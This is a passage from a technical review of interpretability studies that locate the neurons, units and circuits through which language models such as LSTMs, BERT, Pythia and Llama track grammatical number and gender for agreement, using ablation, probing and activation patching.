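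*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) made this prediction before testing it on an Italian model. When the two subjects differed in number, the model got the inner verb wrong more often than right, but did better than chance on the outer verb. The 61 Italian students who took a similar test also found the inner verb harder, but scored slightly above chance on it. *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* (Lakretz, Dehaene and King, 2020) suggests that a small number of specialised units could also explain why people struggle with "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away".

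The failure alone does not prove that these units cause it. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) found it in the English LSTM and in four sizes of GPT-2, an early transformer with no memory cells. All of these models fell below chance on the inner verb when its subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural. The case for the LSTM mechanism is stronger because the researchers predicted the failure from the units before observing it.

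### Setting the units instead of removing them

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, tested whether units in the same English model can also set the verb's number. Instead of zeroing one unit at a time, their method learns which units to overwrite together and which values to give them. It minimises the ratio

P(verb form the model preferred) / P(the other form)

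with penalties for using more units and for changing the model's other predictions. An intervention succeeds if the ratio falls below 1.

Overwriting three or four units at every word flipped the verb's number in 99.3% of held-out sentences. The method chose unit 776 in all 25 runs and unit 988 in 44% of them. De Cao and colleagues list values of −1.00 for unit 776 and 0.19 for unit 988 under "singular", and 0.52 and −1.00 under "plural". These headings probably refer to the verb's number before the intervention, because the values then fit the mechanism. On this reading, the method makes a singular verb plural by giving the plural unit (776) a strongly negative value and moving the singular unit (988) slightly above zero. To make a plural verb singular, it does the reverse.

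The researchers also tried overwriting units only at the subject. Changing five units flipped 88.8% of the verbs. The five were all in the first layer and did not include 776 or 988. This may be because the method overwrites a unit's output but not its memory cell, so a number unit changed at one word would still have the original number stored at the next. First-layer units help determine what enters the cells, and De Cao and colleagues conjecture that the ones they found initialise the memory.

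These success rates are far above the 37% for number in the translator, but the task was easier. De Cao and colleagues compared the probabilities of two verb forms, whereas the translator had to write a new phrase. They also checked for side effects only on the other words of the same simple sentences. One result does suggest that the method is selective. When they used it to switch "he" and "she" after people's occupations, it succeeded in every test sentence by overwriting about three units at every word, and it used none of the units it had chosen for number.

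### Gender units in Italian and French

In the Italian sentence *Il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso* ("The boy next to the woman is short"), the adjective has to be the masculine *basso* even though the feminine *donna* (the "attractor") is closer. In their Italian study, Lakretz and colleagues used 20 models that differed only in their random starting weights. They removed each model's units one at a time, ranked them by how much damage this did, and then removed the top ones together. Removing three units lowered average accuracy to 56% for masculine subjects with a feminine attractor and 52% for feminine subjects with a masculine one. In the model they examined most closely, the top gender unit was positive after feminine subjects and negative after masculine ones, and it held its value until the adjective.

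Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, looked for gender units in eight French models. They tested gender agreement on adjectives, as in *la robe est bleue* ("the dress is blue"), and past participles, as in *la robe est tombée* ("the dress fell"). They put up to eleven words between the noun and the adjective or participle, sometimes including an attractor such as the masculine *sac* ("bag"). Nouns like *robe* and *sac* have only grammatical gender.

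Each model had between one and five units whose removal significantly hurt performance. In the model that Sukumaran and colleagues describe in most detail, unit 1098 was important for the gender of both singular and plural nouns, and unit 870 for the gender of plural nouns. Unit 958 tracked sentence structure, like unit 1150 in English. Removing a single unit could lower accuracy by more than 40% in sentences with an attractor, and performance over long distances fell to near chance.

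Distance alone does not explain these losses. In an earlier study of intact French models with the same design, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2022), in *Do LSTMs See Gender?*, found that extra words between the noun and its target did not reduce accuracy. The models chose the right gender in 98% to 100% of short phrases without an attractor. With an attractor of the opposite gender but the same number, they did worse on plurals than on singulars:

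| Target word | Singular nouns | Plural nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 91% | 86% |
| Past participle | 97% | 92% |

The researchers suspect the articles are the cause, because *le* and *la* show a noun's gender but the plural *les* does not. This might also be why three of the eight models in the 2025 study had separate gender units for singular and plural nouns, although three others had a single unit for both.

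The same units were important for adjectives and participles, which suggests that they encode gender in general and not just the endings of one word class. This is a limited test, though, because both kinds of word follow a form of *être* ("to be") in these sentences and often add the same feminine *-e*. Sukumaran and colleagues also removed units but did not set a gender unit to its masculine value to see whether *bleue* became *bleu*.

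Setting the gender units to zero disrupted agreement with feminine nouns far more than with masculine ones. Sukumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the model produces masculine by default, unless a unit signals feminine. However, the result would be much the same if zero happened to be close to the units' values for masculine nouns. In the Italian model, where one gender has a positive value and the other a negative one, zero lies between them, and the Italian study found no default gender. Mean ablation, which sets the units to their average over a balanced set of nouns, would be a fairer test in French.

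### Singular and masculine as defaults

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, looked for defaults in the English LSTM without removing units. They split the score of each possible next word into a part that came from a chosen phrase, such as the subject, and a part that came from everything else. The network's functions are not additive. For example, tanh(1 + 1) is 0.96, but tanh(1) + tanh(1) is 1.52. So the researchers averaged how much each input added across every possible order of the inputs, which assigns 0.48 to each input in this example.

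This let them separate the words' contribution from that of the intercepts, which are constants the network adds in its gates regardless of the words. The table shows how often the correct verb form scored higher when they kept only part of the information.

| Test sentence | Everything | Subject | Gate intercepts only | Subject without intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 72.7% |
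| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 100% | 7.0% | 99.8% |

The intercepts alone favour the singular verb almost every time. A plural subject is enough to produce a plural verb, but without the intercepts, a singular subject often fails to produce a singular one. Singular is therefore the default, and the model needs evidence from the sentence to choose the plural. The exact figures depend on the method. An earlier calculation, which always put the intercepts first in the order, gave 14.3% instead of 60.5%, though the default was the same.

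Word frequency does not explain this singular default, since the plural verb forms were over five times as common as the singular ones in the training text. The default also seems to conflict with the model's errors, because the model does worse on "The boy near the cars greets" than on "The boys near the car greet". This led Lakretz and colleagues to suggest that it might default to the more frequent plural. Both findings make sense if plural nouns provide strong evidence and singular nouns provide little, since a plural attractor could then override the singular default more easily than a singular attractor could offset a plural subject.

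In Italian, ablation gives clearer evidence of a singular default. When several number units were removed, the models chose the correct verb for a plural subject with a singular attractor only about 10% of the time. If the models had lost singular and plural information equally, their accuracy would have been near 50%.

For English pronouns, the default is masculine, as it often is in translation systems. Jumelet and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because he/she". In the layer that scores the next word, "he" has an intercept of 7.75 and "she" has one of 6.09. By itself, this difference of 1.66 makes "he" about 5.3 times as likely as "she", since e^1.66 ≈ 5.3. Without this advantage, the gate intercepts still favour "he" in 92% to 98% of the sentences with unambiguously gendered people. Here the default matches the training text, where "he" was nearly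 four times as frequent as "she".

Clear evidence of gender overcomes this default. When both people in the sentence were unambiguously female, the full model preferred "he" only 1.2% of the time. Stereotypically female occupations were rarely enough to produce "she". When both people had such occupations, such as nurse and housekeeper, the model still preferred "he" in 84.6% of cases. Stereotypes did have some effect, since this figure rose to 100% with two stereotypically male occupations.

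## Neurons that encode number or gender without controlling the output

Lakretz and colleagues found the LSTM's number units by removing units one at a time, which takes a long time in a large model. A popular shortcut is to rank all the neurons by their weights in a probe, but the top-ranked neurons may have little effect on the model's output.

### Ranking neurons by the weights of a probe

Dalvi and colleagues used this method on LSTM translators and language models. In the translators, a neuron is one of about 2,000 values in the encoder. The researchers recorded these values for every word in 20,000 sentences and labelled each word with, for example, its part of speech. For a word with activations *z*, the probe gives label *l* the probability

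P(*l* | *z*) = exp(θ*ₗ* · *z*) / Σ*ₖ* exp(θ*ₖ* · *z*)

Here θ*ₗ* is a list with one weight per neuron, θ*ₗ* · *z* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the sum runs over all labels *k*. Training looks for the weights that minimise

L(θ) = −Σ*ᵢ* log P(*lᵢ* | *zᵢ*) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

The logarithms make the loss small when the probe gives the correct labels a high probability. The remaining terms penalize large weights, a method known as elastic net regularization. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on the pair. The absolute-value penalty is 1 whether the weights are 1 and 0 or 0.5 and 0.5, but the squared penalty drops from 1 to 0.5 when the weight is split evenly. The squared penalty therefore favors sharing weight between duplicate neurons, which keeps both in the ranking. The absolute-value penalty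 pushes the weights of unhelpful neurons to zero.

Dalvi and colleagues ranked the neurons for each label by the size of their weights and counted how many made up the first 25% of the total weight. It took several dozen neurons to reach that share for nouns, and likewise for verbs and for adjectives, but fewer than ten for question adverbs such as "where" and only a couple for the names of months. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) describes a similar contrast in transformers, where many neurons carry information about verbs and only a few carry information about interjections. These counts depend on the 25% cutoff and on the penalties, since a larger λ₂ brings in more neurons. They also concern whole word classes, not plurals or feminine nouns.

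The closest test to number and gender used detailed grammatical tags, which distinguish, for instance, singular from plural verbs. Dalvi and colleagues retrained the probe on only the top or bottom tenth of the translator's neurons:

| Information available | French tags correct | German tags correct |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 88.0% | 87.3% |
| Top 10% of neurons | 73.5% | 79.3% |
| Bottom 10% of neurons | 65.8% | 75.4% |
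| No neurons, only each word's most frequent tag | 89.5% | 83.7% |

The lowest-ranked neurons in the German model did nearly as well as the highest-ranked ones, so many neurons carry grammatical information. The last row is a bigger concern, because the French probe did worse with all 2,000 neurons than a lookup table that ignores the sentence. A probe could reach 88% by memorising each word's usual tag, and the neurons it ranks highest might then identify words rather than grammatical features.

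The researchers also zeroed neurons in an English-to-French translator, starting with those the probe ranked highest. This lowered translation quality less than starting with the top neurons in their other ranking, which was based on comparing separately trained models, but more than starting with that ranking's bottom neurons. In the language models, they removed neurons only by the comparison ranking. Removing the top neurons raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, much more than removing the bottom ones. The probes in the translation test were for parts of speech and categories of meaning, so it is unclear whether a probe for plurals would have found the neurons that produce plurals.

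### When a good probe hides a bad ranking

Researchers usually check a ranking of neurons by giving the probe only the top-ranked ones and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov object that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. They separated the two by giving each probe rankings from other methods, random rankings, and reversed rankings.

They mainly studied multilingual BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words in many languages, and repeated the tests on a similar model called XLM-R. A neuron here is one of the 768 entries in a word's vector after a given layer, not a value inside an MLP block. The three rankings were:

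- **Linear:** a slightly modified version of the ranking by Dalvi and colleagues.
- **Gaussian:** a ranking from a probe that fits bell curves to the activations, adding whichever neuron improves its accuracy most at each step.
- **Probeless:** a ranking by the difference between a neuron's average values, for example on singular and plural words. It requires no training.

Antverg and Belinkov compared two probes and their neuron rankings across 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In slightly over half of them, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other did with its own ranking in the correct order. High probe accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the top-ranked neurons are the right ones.

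Memorisation explains part of this. The Gaussian probe was better at learning arbitrary labels the researchers had assigned to individual words, so some of its accuracy on real grammar probably came from remembering words too. Sajjad and colleagues point out that linear probes have another weakness, because the typical size of activations differs between layers. A neuron that varies between −0.1 and 0.1 needs ten times the weight of one that varies between −1 and 1 to contribute as much, so it can rank higher just because its values are small. Rescaling all neurons to the same spread before training the probe avoids this.

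### Information that the model does not use

A model may not use everything that a probe can detect. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) illustrates this with nouns that are not the subject. In "The key to the cabinets is", a probe can learn to detect that "cabinets" is plural, but its number should not affect the verb.

Antverg and Belinkov tested whether multilingual BERT uses particular neurons by giving it ordinary sentences with no words hidden, so that it normally reproduced each word. They then changed some neurons on every word that had the property under study. They counted a change as a success if the model produced a different form of the same lemma, such as *niña* instead of *niño*.

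The researchers could usually set about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the output. When they zeroed 600 to 700 neurons, the model mostly produced meaningless punctuation.

Their other intervention was far more effective. They call it "translation" in the geometric sense of moving a point, not the linguistic sense. It is the shift described earlier, which moves each selected neuron by α times the difference between its target and source averages. The value of α was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and fell to 0 for the last one selected. When the researchers shifted 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, 49% of the words changed, and 37% changed to the opposite gender with the same dictionary form. Zeroing 50 neurons from the same ranking changed 1% of the words, and none in the intended way.

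The next table gives the success rates in layer 12, the last layer of multilingual BERT. The number of shifted neurons is in brackets. Shifting more than roughly that many didn't help further.

| Property | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 11% (130) | 4% (60) | 17% (110) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |
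| French number | 7% (110) | 11% (150) | 33% (120) |
| French gender | 14% (170) | 6% (140) | 20% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking was the best at picking small sets of neurons for a probe, but here it came last in four of the five rows. Probeless usually did worse than the others with a probe, but here it came first in every row. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the neurons that encode a property overlap with the neurons the model uses for it, but are not the same set.

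The conclusion is plausible, but this comparison favours Probeless. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its two averages, and Probeless selects the neurons with the largest differences. The intervention therefore moves its neurons the most, which may also be why they caused the most unintended changes. A fairer test would move every set of neurons by the same total amount. In XLM-R, the linear ranking did about as well as Probeless.

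The shifts were also very large. For a neuron at its source average, α = 8 gives a dose of 1 − 2 × 8 = −15, on the scale where an exchange has a dose of −1. A change in the output at that strength shows that the neurons can affect number or gender, but not that they do so when the model runs normally.

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found a clear case of this in Pythia-70m, a small language model. They studied features, which are directions in the model's internal state that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to pick out. Raising one feature's value at the end of phrases like "The dogs that the woman sees" strongly promoted plural verbs. In unmodified sentences, however, its value followed the number of the inner noun, "woman", rather than "dogs", so the model was not using it to make the next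 verb agree with "dogs". Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore recommend also checking that a feature naturally takes clearly different values in singular and plural contexts. They also found the more familiar problem that some features mark plural nouns without affecting the verb.

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether probe accuracy predicted behaviour across 32 transformers. Their probes recovered the grammatical structure of a sentence, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. On subject-verb agreement, differences in probe accuracy explained at most about 4% of the differences in how well the models chose between correct and incorrect sentences. For some of the hardest tests, the researchers also compared results sentence by sentence. Whether the probe found the crucial connection, such as the one between subject and verb, matched whether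 the model succeeded only 40% to 60% of the time. These probes read whole vectors rather than single neurons, so the weak link between probe results and behaviour is not limited to neuron rankings.

### Two number neurons in BERT

A neuron can affect the output without determining which word the model prefers. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found two such neurons in the English version of BERT, as reported in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They were testing the idea that a few MLP neurons store each fact a model knows, and used grammar as a test case because a minimal pair has one correct answer. BERT had to fill the gap in sentences such as "Carl cures ___ horses", where "those" is correct and "that" is not.

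The researchers used gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to the probability of the correct word. One neuron in the tenth of BERT's twelve layers was especially important for "these" and "those" with every noun they tried. Another, in the eleventh layer, was especially important for "this" and "that" with most nouns. Neither was important for words of the opposite number.

When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, all the plural modifiers they tested became less likely, including "two", "both" and "several", which they had not used to find the neuron. Most singular modifiers became more likely. The singular neuron had a weaker, opposite effect, though "single", "unique" and "sole" did not follow this pattern. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which can describe a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often goes with plurals. The researchers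 take this as evidence that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

These shifts rarely changed BERT's choice:

| Words to choose between | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| those/that horses | 100% | 94.8% |
| those/that oases (irregular noun) | 99.5% | 96.9% |
| these/this gray books (with adjective) | 97.1% | 94.4% |
| that/those purple octopus (adjective and irregular noun) | 97.4% | 95.4% |

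A large relative change in probability can leave the model's choice unchanged. Suppose BERT gives "those" a probability of 80% and "that" 1%. If an ablation halves the first and doubles the second, they become 40% and 2%, so "those" is still much more likely.

The experiment only removed information, so it tests whether the neurons are necessary more than whether they are sufficient. BERT's MLP neurons can barely go below zero, so if the plural neuron is inactive on singular nouns, zeroing it gives it nearly the value it would have on a singular noun. But zeroing it does not activate the singular neuron, which a real change from plural to singular presumably would. Zeroing the plural neuron and activating the singular one might have changed more of the choices.

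The result is also less clear-cut outside this one task. When BERT had to choose the noun instead, as in "that grocery store/stores", the search returned more than twenty neurons for singular and more than twenty for plural. For gender, tested with sentences like "Katherine can't help herself/himself", it returned three neurons for the masculine and two for the feminine, with one neuron on both lists. In LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, one neuron appeared on the lists for "himself", singular nouns and plural verbs, so it can hardly represent just one grammatical value. Suppressing the agreement neurons also had less effect in LLaMA-2 than in the much smaller GPT-2.

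Niu and colleagues also tried a stronger intervention, ROME, which permanently changes a model's MLP weights. They edited GPT-2 XL to continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edited model also wrote "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but it still wrote "are" after "The pilots near the dancers". The edit had tied a singular verb to the word "authors" without changing agreement with other plural nouns.

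### Why a small effect does not prove a neuron irrelevant

Backup components can also make an important neuron look irrelevant. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even though they had trained the model without dropout, which randomly switches units off during training and so might encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to individual attention heads in several models and describes the compensation as imperfect and noisy.

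Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give an example from GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads help write the correct name, and the intact model scores it 2.57 points above the competing name. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, or 11%, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

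To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured how much the effect of ablating each head grew after they removed the three main heads. They also removed the main heads while holding the backups at their original outputs, so that the backups could not adjust. The margin then fell sharply, which is good evidence that the adjustment had been preserving it.

Ahmad and colleagues explain compensation differently. In their account, the compensating parts do not switch on after an ablation. They are counterweights that already oppose the main neurons in the intact model, and their opposition disappears along with the signal they oppose. The contribution of such a part is

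contribution = own part + γ × dose

where the dose applies to the main neurons and γ is negative for a counterweight. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false, 68 of the 81 later neurons and directions they tested had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. They had selected the 81 for their connection to words for truth and falsity, so the proportion may not be typical.

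If the same holds for agreement, counterweights would mask the effect of exchanges as well as ablations. Suppose the gap in favour of "are" is 3, where a plural neuron adds 2, a counterweight with γ = −1 and no contribution of its own subtracts 1, and the rest of the model adds 2. Mean ablation, at dose 0, removes both the 2 and the −1, so the gap falls only to 2. An exchange, at dose −1, reverses both, so the gap becomes −2 + 1 + 2 = 1. The neuron's contribution changes by 4, but the gap changes by only 2 and the verb stays plural.

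Compensation may therefore have hidden part of what BERT's plural neuron does, since two layers follow it and other neurons in its own layer may duplicate it. Compensation also makes small drops in accuracy hard to interpret in newer models. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), ablating neurons selected for syntax lowered accuracy on a broad set of English minimal pairs by about 3%. Those neurons might matter little, or others might have compensated for most of their loss. Repeating the ablation after removing the likely backups, as Gong and colleagues did with attention heads, could help show which explanation is correct.

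## Plural-detecting neurons in Pythia and Llama

When Niu and colleagues zeroed BERT's plural neuron, the model still usually chose the right word. Two studies from 2026 looked for sets of neurons that together handle agreement in transformers that write text from left to right. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are enough to nearly reproduce the model's agreement behaviour. Yao and colleagues reduced the main route for agreement in pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one attention head. In this section, a neuron is one value inside an MLP block, after the nonlinear function.

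### Estimating the effect of every neuron at once

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Arora and colleagues tested it on a standard agreement benchmark with four sentence types. For each type, they used 300 minimal pairs to find the neurons and another 40 to test them.

| Sentence type | Sentence and verb | Partner and verb |
|---|---|---|
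| Nothing in between | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

Exchanging each neuron separately, at every word of every sentence, would take about 2.5 billion runs of the model. The group instead estimated the effects with relevance patching, a method it developed at the same time as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*. A neuron's score is the average over all pairs of

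(*v* − *v′*) × ∂*m*/∂*v*

where *v* is its activation on the sentence and *v′* its activation on the partner. The quantity *m* is the score of the right verb minus the score of the partner's verb, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The gradient ∂*m*/∂*v* is the amount by which *m* would rise for each unit of increase in the activation. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all neurons.

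Relevance patching computes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model that freezes several quantities at their values for the current sentence. These include how strongly each attention head attends to each word and how much each neuron's nonlinear function scales its input. For example, Llama's nonlinear function multiplies an input *z* by σ(*z*), which lies between 0 and 1, and the copy treats σ(*z*) as a constant.

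Suppose a plural neuron has an activation of 2 on "keys" and 0 on "key". A later neuron takes this activation as its input *z* and outputs *z*σ(*z*), and each unit of that output raises the gap in favour of "are" by 1. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, the later neuron outputs 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 on "keys" and 0 on "key", so replacing the plural neuron's activation on "keys" with its activation on "key" would lower the gap by 1.76. The ordinary gradient at "keys" is 1.09, because raising *z* also raises σ(*z*), and it gives an estimated drop of 2 × 1.09 = 2.18. Relevance patching holds σ(*z*) fixed at 0.88 and gives 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, the correct drop.

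Relevance patching's estimate is exact here only because the activation on "key" is 0. If that activation were 1, the real change would be 1.03, and the ordinary gradient's estimate of 1.09 would be closer than relevance patching's 0.88. The case for relevance patching is therefore mainly empirical. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with the effects of real exchanges in GPT-2 Large, using sentences where the model must choose between two names. For the outputs of MLP blocks, the correlation with the real effects was 0.956 for relevance patching and 0.006 for the ordinary gradient. They measured whole blocks, not single neurons, so researchers still have to check the top-ranked neurons by intervening on them.

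### Two hundred neurons in Llama

Arora and colleagues checked their ranking in two ways. They kept the top neurons and mean-ablated all the others, to see how much of the agreement behaviour survived. Then they ablated the top neurons and kept the others, to see how much was left. They computed both shares as

(*m* after ablation − *m* with everything ablated) / (*m* of the intact model − *m* with everything ablated)

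The first share should be close to 1 and the second close to 0. With about 200 neurons for each type of sentence, both shares nearly reached these values. When the researchers used entries of the MLP blocks' outputs as units instead, the circuits had to be about 100 times larger. This fits the argument that features tend to line up with single neurons only inside the block.

The count of 200 includes the same neuron more than once if it matters at several words. Only MLP neurons were candidates, so the attention heads kept working and could still carry grammatical number from the subject to the verb. The ablation test shows that these neurons hold most of the number information that passes through the MLP blocks, but not that setting them would turn "are" into "is". The researchers did not test that, but they did set neurons in another task, where a version of Llama had to name the capital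 of the state that contains a given city. Rescaling a single neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

For sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have", they also looked at the texts that activated the neurons most strongly:

| Neuron | Where it matters | What activates it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, no. 4140 | Subject, preposition | Positive on plurals in several languages, including English acronyms such as "EVs" |
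| Layer 19, no. 12056 | Subject, preposition, last noun | Negative on English plural subjects such as "they"; positive, less consistently, on Spanish and Portuguese plural forms of "can", such as *podem* |
| Layer 29, no. 10537 | Last noun | Positive or negative before forms of "be" in several languages |
| Layer 30, no. 11158 | Last noun | Positive on English "it"; negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns |
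| Layer 30, no. 13476 | Last noun | Positive at the end of joined names such as "Chen and Sandino"; negative on German and Ukrainian plural forms |

The important neurons at the subject are mostly in the middle layers and respond to the noun's number. Those at the last noun, where the model predicts the verb, are mostly in the late layers and relate more to the verb's form. Only the first neuron in the table fits the label "plural neuron" well.

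A Llama neuron's activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive because it is the product of two values that the block computes from the same input. The neuron's output weights are fixed, so the two signs have opposite effects on the rest of the network. The last neuron in the table is therefore puzzling, because both of its signs occur with plurals, if we count two joined names as plural because they take a plural verb.

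Automatic labels are not yet a reliable way to find such neurons. The neuron in layer 19 had the highest score of all neurons at the subject, but a search of the labels for "plural" would have missed it. Its label includes *podem* for positive values and "direct references to objects or concepts" for negative ones.

### From "keys" to "are" in pythia-1b

Yao and colleagues studied sentences like "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", and used "The key to the cabinet" as their illustration. Their measures of necessity and sufficiency are

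necessity = (*G* − *G*_ablated) / *G*

sufficiency = (*G* − *G*_exchanged) / (*G* − *G*_partner)

where *G* is the intact model's agreement gap, *G*_ablated is the gap after mean ablation of the circuit, and *G*_exchanged is the gap after an exchange with the partner sentence. *G*_partner is the gap, for the same two verbs, when the model actually reads the partner sentence, so it is negative.

In the intact model, *G* was 3.48. Ablating the 18 neurons and the head lowered it to 0.76, so necessity was (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%. Exchanging them lowered it to −2.29. Since *G*_partner was −3.48, sufficiency was (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%. The right verb was typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one before the exchange (e^3.48 ≈ 32), and the wrong one was about 10 times as likely as the right one afterwards. These are averages, and the researchers do not report how many individual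 sentences flipped.

The circuit begins at the subject, with ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 (the first layer is number 0). The researchers measured their average activations on 447 pairs of nouns and 144 other words, each after "The". These are four of the ten:

| Neuron | Singular nouns | Plural nouns | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, no. 7988 | −0.12 | 1.80 | −0.10 |
| Layer 8, no. 6308 | −0.09 | 2.83 | −0.06 |
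| Layer 9, no. 5060 | −0.11 | 3.55 | −0.09 |
| Layer 12, no. 1535 | −0.08 | 2.87 | 0.01 |

These neurons are active on "keys" and nearly inactive on "key" and on words that are not nouns. The singular is therefore the absence of a plural signal, which resembles the singular default in the LSTM. Zero ablation would therefore affect plural and singular nouns very differently. For the neuron in layer 9, setting the activation to 0 is a dose of −0.94 on a plural noun, which is almost a complete exchange, and +0.94 on a singular noun, which changes almost nothing.

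The ten neurons probably strengthen an existing plural signal. When the researchers mean-ablated the whole MLP block of layer 0 at the subject, the loss on the correct verb rose by 0.82, while the same ablation in layer 5 had almost no effect. They suspect that layer 0 builds the number signal, but the evidence is weak because this ablation may also delete much of the model's information about the noun.

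At "cabinet", where the model has to predict the verb, head 7 of layer 13 looks back at "keys" and copies its number. It also reads number from the preposition, about half as strongly, so some other part of the model must already have passed the number to "to". This head produces 256 numbers. Yao and colleagues used a method that searches for the direction whose exchange has the largest effect on the verb, and found that a single direction accounts for everything the head does for agreement:

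| Part of the head's output | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 dimensions | 67% | 68% |
| One direction | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| The other 255 dimensions | −4.5% | −3.3% |

The negative figures mean that the other dimensions slightly favour the wrong verb. The one direction is a weighted mixture of the 256 numbers, so the model carries the plural from the subject to the verb as a direction rather than as the value of a single neuron.

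The circuit ends with eight neurons in layers 14 and 15, which influence the model's choice of verb at "cabinet". Neuron 1160 of layer 14 averages an activation of 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones. It raises the scores of "are", "were" and "have" and lowers those of "is", "was" and "has". At this stage the model also has neurons for the singular. Neuron 4146 does the reverse of neuron 1160, averaging 1.67 after singular subjects and −0.05 after plural ones, and neuron 6888 has a similar role to neuron 4146.

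The other five neurons favour the wrong verb. Four of them are active after plural subjects and one after singular subjects. Ablating any one of them increased the agreement gap by 2.7% to 7.0%, and ablating all five increased it by 24.7%. They resemble the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found in larger models. Strengthening the four that are active after plural subjects should make "are" less likely, even though they would count as plural neurons if judged by their activations alone.

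### How much the 18 neurons do

The neurons and the head together score 83%, and the head alone scores 68%. Exchanging the whole circuit overwrites the head's output, so the ten neurons at the subject can then affect the verb only through other heads. The 83% is therefore little evidence of what the plural detectors could do by themselves. In a separate count, the researchers needed about 31 of the top-ranked neurons at the subject to reach 50% on both measures. The ten neurons would probably not reach that level, and so would probably not turn "are" into "is" without the head.

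Yao and colleagues say they made a series of judgement calls when building the circuit. They followed only one head, although a head in layer 15 also carries some number information, and they left out layer 0 and all neurons at the preposition. They found most of the candidate neurons through relevance patching and added a few by hand because their outputs lined up with the directions that encode number. This gave 21 candidates, from which they removed the three whose loss mattered least. A smaller circuit might be possible, and these 18 neurons may not be the best 18.

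Several checks suggest that the 18 neurons were still a good choice. All of them rank in the top 35 under both relevance patching and another gradient method. Exchanging the head and every MLP neuron in the layers and positions under study raises sufficiency by only 5 points, to 88%, with over 6,000 times as many neurons. The researchers also left the circuit unchanged and replaced the activations of the other neurons in those layers and positions with activations from random sentences of the opposite grammatical number. The agreement gap stayed about the same, at 3.54.

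The circuit also works on sentences that the researchers did not use to find it:

| Test sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original type | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Clause about the subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Clause with its own subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing in between | The guard | 67% | 78% |
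| Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

The Wikipedia test had only 80 sentences, and the researchers wrote each one's partner themselves. It is still useful because its subjects are mostly things and abstractions ("walls", "origins", "symptoms"), whereas the circuit came from sentences about guards and doctors. Sufficiency was also 82% with new nouns for people and 85% with 36 new verbs. Adding adjectives, or an opening phrase such as "At the office", kept sufficiency between 81% and 88%.

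Activations from one type of sentence usually worked when inserted into another. The exception was activations from "The guard", which gave a sufficiency of only 53% to 59% in the longer sentences. In "The guard", the subject is also the last word before the verb, so one position handles what two positions handle in the longer sentences.

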